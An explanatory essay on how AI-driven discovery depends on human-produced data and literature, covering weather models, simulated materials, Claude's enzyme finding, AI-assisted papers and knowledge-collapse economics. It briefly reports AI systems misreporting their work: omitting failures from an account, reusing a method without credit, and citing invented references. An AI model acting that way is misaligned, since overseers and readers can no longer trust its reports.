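AI weather models learn mainly from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based forecasting model. The method is a weighted average carried out for millions of quantities at once. Suppose a short forecast gives a temperature of 12°C with a typical error of 2°, and a thermometer reads 10°C with a typical error of 1°. The best combined estimate moves from the forecast towards the reading by a fraction K:

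K = 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

The estimate is therefore 12 − 0.8 × 2 = 10.4°C, with a typical error of about 0.9°, smaller than that of either source alone. The next short forecast starts from this estimate, and the cycle repeats. The physics model provides estimates where there was no thermometer, so a reanalysis covers the whole globe.

GenCast, a Google DeepMind model from 2024, was trained on weather data for 1979 to 2018. Techyes (2024) reported that it beat ENS, the leading physics-based system for forecasting a range of possible outcomes, in 97.2% of comparisons. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's newer cyclone model, described in a Nature paper from August 2026, was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on IBTrACS, an expert-curated database of past cyclones. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about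 as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

That cyclone database covers only about 5,000 storms. The world has roughly 80 or 90 tropical storms a year, so each season adds less than 2% to the record, and more money can't make it grow faster. The strongest storms are rarer still. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained an AI weather model without any cyclones of Category 3 or above, and it then badly underestimated Category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some of them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. So an AI weather model can apply what it learns in one region to another, but has much more trouble with storms stronger than any in its data, which matters if a warming climate produces some.

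Models that forecast ordinary weather lose accuracy slowly when their training data are not updated. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained versions of GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model, on data ending in successive years from 2017 to 2020, and tested them all on 2021 weather. The version with the oldest data was still competitive with the best physics-based forecast, though versions trained on newer data did better.

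A weather forecast also depends on observations of current weather. The cyclone model's forecast for Hurricane Milton, for instance, starts from the state of the whole atmosphere in October 2024, and any error in that starting state grows. If errors double every two days, a typical figure for large weather systems, a 15% larger starting error shortens the useful forecast by 2 × log₂(1.15), or about 0.4 days. That is around 10 hours, close to half of the one-day gain from the new cyclone model.

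In 2019 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reran its forecasts without any aircraft measurements. Short-range errors in wind and temperature at cruising altitude rose by up to 15%, and forecasts were worse up to seven days ahead. The effect was much smaller near the ground. ECMWF used a physics-based model, but most AI weather models begin from the same kind of starting state, so their forecasts would lose much of the same accuracy.

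The pandemic repeated this experiment by accident in 2020, when it grounded most flights and so cut the number of weather observations from aircraft. Ingleby and colleagues (2021) found it hard to see any significant drop in the accuracy of global forecasts, partly because accuracy varies so much from day to day, and they stressed how much satellites now contribute. Losing one source of observations is therefore a modest problem, but losing all of them would be disastrous within days, and after about two weeks forecasts would be no better than the seasonal average.

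People wrote the physics model that turns observations into a starting state, but daily forecasting may not need it for much longer. Allen, Markou and colleagues (2025) built Aardvark, which uses only neural networks to turn observations directly into a forecast. It learned from reanalysis, so it still depends on the physics model's past output.

### Materials learned from a simulation

A model can also learn from a simulation instead of measurements. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), by Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes GNoME, which searches for stable crystals. Its training data came from density functional theory, a standard approximate way to calculate a material's energy from quantum mechanics. GNoME predicted which crystals would be stable, the simulation calculated their energies, and the results went back into the training data. Over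 several rounds, the share of GNoME's proposals that were calculated to be stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%.

The GNoME project started from about 48,000 crystals already identified as stable and listed 381,000 new ones. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them, which is good evidence that the method can find real materials. But the 80% figure measures how often GNoME's predictions agree with the simulation it was trained to match. Measuring how often they are right about real materials requires laboratory experiments.

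A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make materials that simulations, including some from Google DeepMind, had predicted to be stable. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic materials prediction and autonomous synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds in a disordered form, and that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

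The simulation usually assigns each kind of atom its own fixed places in the crystal, at a temperature of absolute zero. In a real crystal, two similar metals often occupy the same sites at random. Where they share a site half and half, this disorder adds an entropy of k·ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At T kelvin, the entropy lowers the disordered crystal's free energy by about 0.06·T millielectronvolts per site. If the simulation finds the ordered crystal more stable by 30 millielectronvolts per site, the disordered one is still more stable above about 500 kelvin, or 230°C. Furnaces for making such compounds run far hotter than that, and on cooling the atoms may move too slowly to become ordered.

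More simulated data of the same kind would not have corrected this error, because the simulation's assumptions were wrong. The automated analysis missed the error, but chemists recognised it because they knew the disordered compounds and could see that the X-ray patterns fitted them. An improved program could check for disorder, and newer ones may well do so, but somebody had to notice that the check was missing.

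### A discovery in stored DNA

Anthropic set up its own biology group and laboratory in the spring of 2026. The first result came on September 23, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had found a system in viruses that infect bacteria "with only high-level direction from our scientists." The system consists of an enzyme, a partner gene and a long run of repeated DNA.

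Claude searched DNA that laboratories had already sequenced. Much of it came from metagenomics, in which researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater, for example, without growing the organisms first. This method detects viruses and microbes that older ones miss. The enzyme belongs to "jumbo" phages, viruses that infect bacteria and have genomes of more than 200,000 DNA letters. As of 2017 researchers had isolated only 93 of these, partly because the filters they used to collect viruses hold back the large ones. Without years of sampling by other people, Claude would have had very little to search.

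*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team gave Claude a single brief to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The work took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions. One agent carried out each task and a second reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 possible partner families and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

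An AI agent made the discovery during a detour, when it noticed a repeating pattern in the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues contrast this with standard search software, which sorts sequences by features chosen in advance and so misses anything unexpected. The discovery is a counterexample to Ding and Li's finding, cited by Bisht and colleagues, that language models consistently missed anomalies. But the agent only had to recognise that something was odd, whereas the models in Ding and Li's simulations had to give up a hypothesis because of an anomaly.

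Recognising the pattern also drew on earlier human discoveries. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a gene-editing tool, and researchers first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat. An agent trained on literature from before the discovery of CRISPR might have seen the repeats without recognising their significance.

Laboratory tests have confirmed only part of the result. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In other researchers' published data on a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, those RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus probably uses them for something. Constantin reports that the team had not yet shown that the enzyme is active. Nobody knows what the system does, and there is no evidence that it edits genes.

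Claude may not have been the first to make the finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen expert's team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the new finding matched the team's work. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) gives the account of that expert, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who kept drafts of a doctoral dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account and told CNN that "It is essentially the same finding." Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and can't prove a connection, but suspects that the search relied on more earlier science and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

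As in the Navier–Stokes dispute, outsiders can't settle the matter because the earlier work is unpublished. If Claude did draw on it, the result depended on a new human idea as well as on stored data. If it didn't, a person and a machine found the same pattern independently, which would be strong evidence that the DNA archives were enough. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the AI less credit. According to Recul, he says such systems do tedious work very well when specialists direct them, and points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

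### Which data need people

All these collections depend on instruments, but they differ in how much skilled human work is needed to get a usable record. A weather satellite needs engineers and a budget, but it sends back measurements whether or not anyone is doing research. To determine a protein structure, someone has to produce the protein, which may not crystallise for years, and often someone has to decide that the protein is worth the effort.

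| Data | Source of new data | What people still do | How fast a frozen copy would age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations for today's forecast | Satellites, balloons, buoys, aircraft | Launch, repair and replace instruments | Days |
| Past weather, for training | The same observations, plus a physics model | Curate the storm records | Years to decades |
| DNA and protein sequences | Sequencing machines | Collect samples and label records | Months for a fast-changing virus, decades for most proteins |
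| Protein structures | X-ray sources and electron microscopes | Choose proteins, prepare samples, resolve hard cases | Very slowly, but gaps would remain |
| Simulated crystals | Computers | Choose the approximations and test the results | Hardly at all, but errors would remain |

Sequencing is probably the easiest biological measurement to continue without researchers. Machines read the sequences, and collecting seawater requires only simple equipment, such as a boat and a bottle. Yoon and colleagues say that the databases double in size every four years. At that rate, an archive frozen today would be half the size it would otherwise have been after four years, and an eighth after twelve. Agents would also lose chances to make discoveries like the one in September, since they can't find a virus that nobody has sampled.

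Labeling those sequences is harder to automate. Anthropic describes how inconsistent public records mislead agents, which may mistake a partial genome for a complete one, confuse the segments of a virus, or miss relevant entries because laboratories filled in the same field differently. Careful software could fix some of these mistakes. Fixing others requires knowing how a sample was taken, and if the person who took it never wrote that down, no later measurement can recover it.

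Weather forecasting could continue for a long time after human research stopped if governments kept paying for satellites and staff kept launching balloons, but improving the forecasts would be harder. The supply of new structures of drugs bound to unfamiliar proteins would fall fastest, because producing them still depends on skilled people in laboratories. These structures are also among the measurements that AlphaFold most lacks.

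## AI-written papers as input to later research

AI systems also depend on the scientific literature, which AI now helps to write. Research agents search published papers for methods and evidence and then write papers of their own. Later agents can retrieve those papers, and developers can train new models on them. If people stopped publishing, every new paper would come from this loop.

A letter in *AI Slop Risks Future Discovery* (Issues in Science and Technology) predicts, without giving data, that AI-generated papers will eventually outnumber human ones and that the loop in which AI papers feed later research is then "likely to degenerate into model collapse". Researchers have mainly measured the number of AI-generated papers and the errors in their reference lists, and know much less about how those papers affect later research.

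### How many papers AI helps to write

Most estimates of LLM-assisted writing rely on words that language models overuse. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tracked 379 such words, including "delves" and "potential", in 1.2 million biomedical papers. Even "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend.

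Let q be the share of abstracts that contain a word, p the share that would contain it without AI, and β the share that AI helped to write. If every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, q would equal (1 − β)p + β. In reality some of them lack it, so solving for β gives a lower bound:

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

For the word "these", the bound is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. A set of words gives a tighter bound, because nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one of them. With this method, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that AI had helped write 89% of full papers by December 2025.

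Earlier estimates were much lower. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compared several and arrived at about 10% of papers published in 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues put that year's figure at 52%, and attribute much of the difference to studies that used q − p itself as the estimate. Their own method assumes that human vocabulary would have followed its old trend, although people may pick up words from the AI text they read. But in a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used AI for writing, which supports a high figure.

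These numbers count papers written with AI assistance, which can mean a single edited paragraph. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) put the share in astronomy at 87% for the first half of 2026. Almost all the astronomers who declared their use of AI said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing. In biomedicine, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of short samples from Discussion sections but only 32% of those from Methods sections. A paper that reports a new measurement still adds that measurement to the record even if a model polished the prose, so we can infer very little from the 89% figure about how many findings come from AI.

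### The rise in submissions

Counting papers avoids the need to detect AI text. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted before peer review), received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Contaldi (2026) shows that from 2022 to late 2025 the growth came from computer science, while papers outside that field grew by about 8% a year, close to arXiv's long-run rate. Growth in the other fields then sped up, a few months after developers released models that could work alone for long periods.

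| Field (without papers also listed under computer science) | Growth, January–September 2025 | Growth, January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6% | 44% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 4% | 22% |
| Condensed matter physics | 9% | 17% |
| Astrophysics | 12% | 14% |
| High-energy physics, experiment | 14% | 11% |
| Quantitative biology | 20% | −3% |

The fields that grew most are those in which a person can finish a paper at a desk. Theorists and experimenters in high-energy physics share conferences and funders, but only the theorists' output rose sharply. This fits the idea that AI can add arguments to the literature more easily than it can add measurements. The counts don't identify which papers AI wrote or measure their quality. Something else that affected theoretical fields in early 2026 could also have produced the same pattern, though Contaldi knows of no candidate.

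The number of mathematics papers rose from 3,945 to 8,203 between September 2025 and September 2026. About two thirds of that growth came from additional authors rather than from higher output per author. Single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049.

How much AI raises one researcher's output is less certain. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 2.1 million preprints, found gains of 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. It dated each author's adoption of AI to the first month in which an abstract looked AI-written. Contaldi cites an objection from Renault and colleagues that authors are more likely to be flagged in months when they post more papers. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of abstracts, an author with one paper that month has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and an author with three has a 27% chance. Renault and colleagues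 found an apparent gain even with placebo adoption dates.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Contaldi expected it to have little effect, because fewer than a quarter of September's mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month. Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to volunteer moderators' time rather than to how much science people do.

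### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. These errors are unusually easy to count, so they give the best measurements of how AI mistakes enter the literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before ChatGPT, because some real references also fail to match due to bad formatting or obscure sources. By August 2025 this excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles, and 0.39% on arXiv. They estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025 across four collections.

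The invented references mostly appear a few at a time in papers that otherwise look normal. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references in arXiv submissions get past its moderators. They also followed biology preprints to publication and found that 85% of the invented references remained in the journal version.

The number of fabricated references in published papers is uncertain. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a Lancet study by Topaz and colleagues that found 4,046 in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Their estimate is a statistical excess, which can include fabrications that nobody could confirm one by one but can also reflect any other change that made references harder to match. Both studies found a steep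 rise. In the Lancet study, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

An agent that looks for an invented paper will usually find nothing, which limits the harm. But Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that exist only because other papers cite them. A program that checks references against such a database could accept invented papers as real.

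### Publication bias in automated research

Journals have always published successes more readily than failures. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, considers what happens when AI systems start from that record, and defines a "null result gap":

Δ = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that hold up

For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% as the share of studies presented as successful and 36% as the share that hold up, the latter from a project that repeated 100 studies. The difference, Δ, is 0.56. Chauhan's estimates of Δ for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Both rest largely on attempts to repeat laboratory research on cancer, so the difference between them suggests how rough these estimates are.

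Chauhan then multiplies three factors to estimate how much an automated research system would amplify the gap. Searching contributes 1.4, because positive results are easier to find. Writing contributes 1.3, because models turn mixed evidence into a confident story. Automated review contributes 1.2, because AI judges favour fluent and confident claims. The product is about 2.18, or 1.52 with more cautious factors.

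Nobody has measured these factors in a working system. Chauhan chose them with related studies in mind, including one in which AI summaries of research overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The definition also requires every factor to be at least 1, so the calculation can only show amplification or no change, although an agent that deliberately searched for failed replications might have a factor below 1. The result therefore makes Chauhan's argument more precise but isn't evidence for it.

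Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs out with use. Many papers supported it, but in 2016 a large multi-laboratory project found little sign of the effect. An agent that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose new treatments based on the theory without making anything up. That failure is famous, so a current model would probably know about it. Unpublished failures are a bigger problem, because no search can find them. If people stopped doing experiments, automated laboratories would have to do the replications that expose such mistakes.

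Models have also missed documented problems with papers. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that were retracted or under suspicion, and none of the reports mentioned this. In another study, three chatbots relied on 84 of 93 retracted articles about stem cells. Those models are now old, and an agent can look up retractions in a public database if its designers tell it to.

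### Repeated work that looks like new evidence

AI-written research can also repeat existing work without credit. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-written research documents for borrowing. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one. The sample was small, and the systems that wrote the documents are no longer current. But GPT-6 Astra reimplemented SDPO for Epoch AI in 2026 without mentioning SDPO in the write-up, so newer models still do this at least sometimes.

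Repeating a finding is dangerous when readers mistake the repetition for confirmation. Suppose that one in ten hypotheses in a field is true, and that experiments give positive results for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. After one positive result, a hypothesis has a 64% chance of being true. After three independent positive results, the chance is 99.8%. If two of the three papers come from agents that read the first and restated its finding, the chance is still 64%, but an agent that counts each paper as independent evidence will estimate it at 99.8%.

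Chauhan calls this "replication laundering" and concedes that the evidence for it is only indirect. It is probably the most serious risk in the loop if human research stops, because confirming a repeated claim takes new experiments.

### Whether AI narrows the topics that people study

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in January 2026) is the largest study of variety in research. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. The study used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, 310,957 papers that used AI, mostly older machine learning methods. Compared with other researchers, those who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

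To measure variety, Hao and colleagues used software that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They then measured the diameter of the region covered by each sample of papers. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. They also found that AI users concentrate on topics with plenty of data.

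Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. Productive scientists may adopt new tools earlier, and topics with plenty of data may attract both AI and many researchers. They also compare papers that use AI with papers that don't, rather than science with and without AI. If AI papers add to other work instead of replacing it, they can cluster together without reducing the range of topics that science as a whole covers. Shared terms like "neural network" might also make AI papers appear closer together even when their subjects differ.

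The bioengineer Hyunjin Shim makes a related argument, reported in ScienceBlog's *Why AI May Be Making Scientific Discovery More Uniform, Not More Creative*. Shim, who works on drug-resistant infections, argues that they call for radically new treatments, but that AI has encouraged more searching for the usual kind of small-molecule drug. The example is plausible, but Shim doesn't measure the effect. Neither Shim nor Hao and colleagues tested research agents that choose their own topics. The nearest evidence is Prime Intellect's speedrun, in which nearly all the models arrived at similar ideas.

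### When agents read other agents' work

In some experiments, agents have benefited from each other's papers. Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, built a preprint server for agents and asked them to find better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini, a small model, on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. Before each new project, the agents read five papers by earlier agents and five from arXiv. Over the course of 40 papers, the best score rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. Agents that could read earlier agents' work improved more than agents that worked in isolation, and several teams sharing papers with each other did better still.

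With 500 problems, chance can easily shift a score by two points, so an eight-point gain is probably real. But 78.2% is the best score among the many methods that the agents tried on the same problems, so it overstates how well the method would do on new ones. The best method's average improvement was only 3.3% on other tests, compared with 11.4% on MATH-500. The agents could also read human papers throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that they could work without them.

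In *Athanor* (2026), four agents trained a language model together. One agent found that the model often got stuck repeating itself and worked out a fix that cut these failures on a set of test questions from 86 to 18. All four agents were using the fix within six hours. Of the 32 versions of the model the team evaluated after hour 84, 28 drew on training by all four agents. The agents had shared little until a person told them, about 16 hours in, that the team's submission was what counted, a rule missing from their instructions.

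Both experiments had a test that quickly showed whether an idea worked, which *Athanor* names as the condition under which sharing helps. Without such a test, a shared literature could spread errors as efficiently as good ideas. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers spotted many of the serious faults, but the agents never fixed the underlying problems.

People have also found some AI-written papers useful, including Contaldi's study of arXiv. Contaldi chose the questions and reviewed the analysis, while Claude Opus 5.5 collected the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that this work would otherwise have taken at least a working week. In mathematics, other researchers have already built on one of OpenAI's October papers. Both examples came to light because they worked, and nobody appears to have measured how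 often AI-written papers help later research.

### Is model collapse the likely result?

The letter in Issues in Science and Technology assumes that models will "continue to ingest the growing body of AI-generated scientific outputs". They probably will, but that isn't enough to cause model collapse. In experiments, the damage was worst when model output replaced human text, whereas new papers are added to an archive that still holds the old ones. Most current papers also contain data or ideas from people, even if AI helped with the wording.

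Scientific papers are a small part of the text that language models train on. If a paper averages 15,000 tokens, a year of arXiv submissions at September's rate comes to about 7 billion tokens. That is less than 0.1% of the 10 trillion or more tokens in the training text for Claude Opus 5. Developers may give scientific papers extra weight, and their share could rise, but a general decline in the quality of language models would have to come mostly from other text.

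A loss of specialised knowledge is more plausible, since papers are the main source of it. Le's small models became worse at predicting rare technical words after training mostly on synthetic abstracts, but a weak model wrote those abstracts, nobody checked them, and they did not report actual research.

The current evidence therefore doesn't support the word "likely". It fits better with the narrower worry in Manchon's comment, that poor AI output lowers the quality of the work that follows. This can happen without any change to a model's parameters, because an unreliable paper can mislead an agent as soon as the agent retrieves it, even if the agent's training data were excellent. If people stopped publishing, old papers would remain, but in fields without a fast and reliable check, a growing share of what agents retrieved would be earlier agents' interpretations of those papers.

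### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Penalties are the simplest response. Since the summer of 2026, authors who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv have risked a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). The rule requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as an invented reference or a leftover instruction from the model. Software can find many invented references before publication, but Zhao and colleagues warn that detecting a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support is much harder.

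Papers could also be labeled. A label that says only that authors used AI would apply to about nine in ten biomedical papers, so it would hardly help readers choose among them. Chauhan proposes that AI systems disclose which literature they searched, whether it included failed studies and retractions, and whether the systems' own reports can re-enter that literature. *Knows* (2026) proposes a shared format that agents could use to exchange claims and evidence directly. A label would have to identify the experiment behind each claim for three papers about one experiment to count only once. Turgeman and Tirer's mathematical model supports the general idea, because knowing which data are real helps a great deal in it. But no study appears to have tested whether such labels make automated research more reliable.

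Results with machine-checked proofs have the strongest evidence, because a reader who has checked the formal statement can rely on the proof without trusting whoever wrote it. But few claims outside mathematics and software can be proved.

The closest substitute in other fields is published data, including data from failures. The chemistry model that Bisht and colleagues describe, trained on unpublished failed reactions, did better than experienced chemists. However, Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, point out that preparing data seldom advances a researcher's career. They cite a project that spent 329.5 hours reconciling nine files from a cancer imaging archive.

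Agents could record failures more easily, because their logs already contain every run. In *Agora* (2026), agents share their work through Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, so that later agents can see what has been tried and which claims still need checking. The logs would have to be public, though, because an agent's account may leave out the failures, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did in Epoch AI's test.

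## Whether people are producing less new knowledge

People are still doing research, but AI helps write so many papers that the growing number of them doesn't measure how much new knowledge people are adding.

Human research would shrink if fewer people did it, but the same number of people might instead do different research, such as explaining AI's proofs rather than looking for their own. They would still be adding definitions, questions and corrections to the record, so the two changes would affect AI-driven discovery differently.

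### Why good advice can weaken learning

AI could reduce what people find out even while it helps each of them, according to an economic model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). Each person in the model makes a decision, such as how to invest or which treatment to give. A good decision takes general knowledge, which is the same for everybody, such as how bonds work or what causes a disease. It also takes knowledge of the particular case, such as the investor's plans or the patient's symptoms. In the model, knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge.

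The effort people put into learning about their own case also produces a little general knowledge that everybody can later use. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug, for example, mainly wants a working system and would gain little from publishing a clear explanation, even though it would help many others. People therefore choose how hard to work based only on their private benefit.

When an AI gives people accurate advice about their particular cases, they make less effort to work out the answers themselves. Each person is better off at first, but the community gains less general knowledge. Because knowledge of a particular case is useful only in combination with general knowledge, the next generation has even less reason to learn.

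Let X be the precision of general knowledge, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's best estimate. Let n be the precision that everyone's effort adds in one generation, and Σ² the variance that comes from changes in the world, such as new diseases or new financial products. Then:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + n) + Σ²

Suppose X starts at 1 and Σ² is 0.25. If people learn nothing new, 1/X rises to 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, so the precision X falls by half after four generations. To keep X at 1, people have to add 1/3 in every generation. If the world never changed, Σ² would be zero, and X could stop growing but never fall. The model therefore fits medicine better than mathematics, because proved theorems remain true.

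Whether general knowledge falls to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people's effort changes when the reward for extra effort changes by 1%. If effort e has a cost of e^α/α, this elasticity is 1/(α − 1). When it is below 4, knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower when the AI's advice is more accurate. When it is above 4, knowledge disappears in every community if the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, and with less accurate AI it disappears only in communities that start with too little.

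An elasticity of 4 is very high, since it means halving the reward cuts effort to a sixteenth. Economists' estimates of how working hours respond to pay are mostly below 1, although learning may respond more strongly. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the figure because their paper is purely theoretical. A lower but stable level of knowledge therefore looks more plausible than a complete collapse.

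They find that people do best in the long run with AI of limited accuracy, and suggest that a regulator could make its advice less precise. The design of the AI may matter too. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved collective learning in every setting they modelled, and that replacing them with a single global system made at least one part of that learning worse.

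### Who produces general knowledge

The result depends on the assumption that new general knowledge comes only from people learning for their own purposes. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this in an extension where AI adds some general knowledge itself, as game-playing programs and theorem provers do. Knowledge then cannot collapse completely. In the example above, if machines added the 1/3 in every generation, X would stay at 1 with no human effort. More accurate advice still lowers the level at which knowledge settles, as long as human effort contributes something.

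In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model includes nobody whose main job is producing general knowledge. Robbins compares the missing people to grandmothers, whose help in raising children, according to some anthropologists, shaped how long humans live. Experienced doctors don't teach to get advice about a single case, so AI advice doesn't remove their reason to teach. Adding such people to the model has the same mathematical effect as adding machine discoveries.

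This objection is strong for scientific research, because universities and companies pay researchers to produce general knowledge. But experts start as beginners, and *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how beginners learn by working beside experts. In the model, automating routine tasks that teach beginners little can raise long-run growth, but automating the tasks they learn from lowers it unless the automation also lets experts take on enough extra work to make up for the loss. If the loss isn't made up, Robbins's experts would protect general knowledge for about the length of a career.

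Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about scientists. In his model, questions lie along a line and neighbouring questions have similar answers. If researchers know a drug's effect at 10 mg and at 50 mg, AI can predict the effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg. Scientists earn more for answers that help other people make decisions, and AI makes a new answer more useful by predicting the answers that lie between it and older ones.

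In a model by Gans, scientists ignore AI that can fill only small gaps in knowledge. When it can fill medium-sized gaps, they may choose less ambitious questions so that AI can fill the gap. When it can fill large ones, they choose questions further from existing knowledge than they would without AI. But Gans assumes that AI never makes such distant discoveries itself, and the mathematical results of 2026 make that harder to accept. Gans's *Growth in AI Knowledge* (2025) is less optimistic, finding that AI may make the economy more efficient in the short term while slowing the advance of new ideas.

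Model collapse, in which AI gets worse from training on its own output, could add to the problem. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models people who choose between doing a task themselves, using AI and not doing it at all. The effect on welfare depends on how much reason they had to do the task without AI and on how severe the collapse is.

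### The decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is the best-documented case of people contributing less. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares posting there with posting on four similar sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Two were programming sites for users in Russia and China, where ChatGPT wasn't officially available. The other two were mathematics forums, and ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time. Six months after ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites.

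The drop affected beginners and experts alike, and other users' votes on the posts hardly changed, so ChatGPT was not just replacing poor questions. Activity fell most for the most widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training data.

Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT, and many users blamed unfriendly moderation. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, point out that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites attributes to ChatGPT anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. They instead compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities on the site over the same months. Posts asking for advice rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%.

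They then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as those in earlier studies. However, their main comparison covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, when many people had not yet started using it.

Stack Overflow's later losses are too large to put down to its earlier decline. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

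| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

The number of questions fell by about 8% a year between 2016 and 2022, then by about 57% a year over the next three years. The counts leave out deleted questions, so they probably understate the earlier years. By 2025, half of professional developers used AI tools every day, so AI is the most likely reason for the faster fall.

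The questions people still ask are harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI sort 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. Basic questions made up about 33% of the total before ChatGPT and 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first and that more complex knowledge persists.

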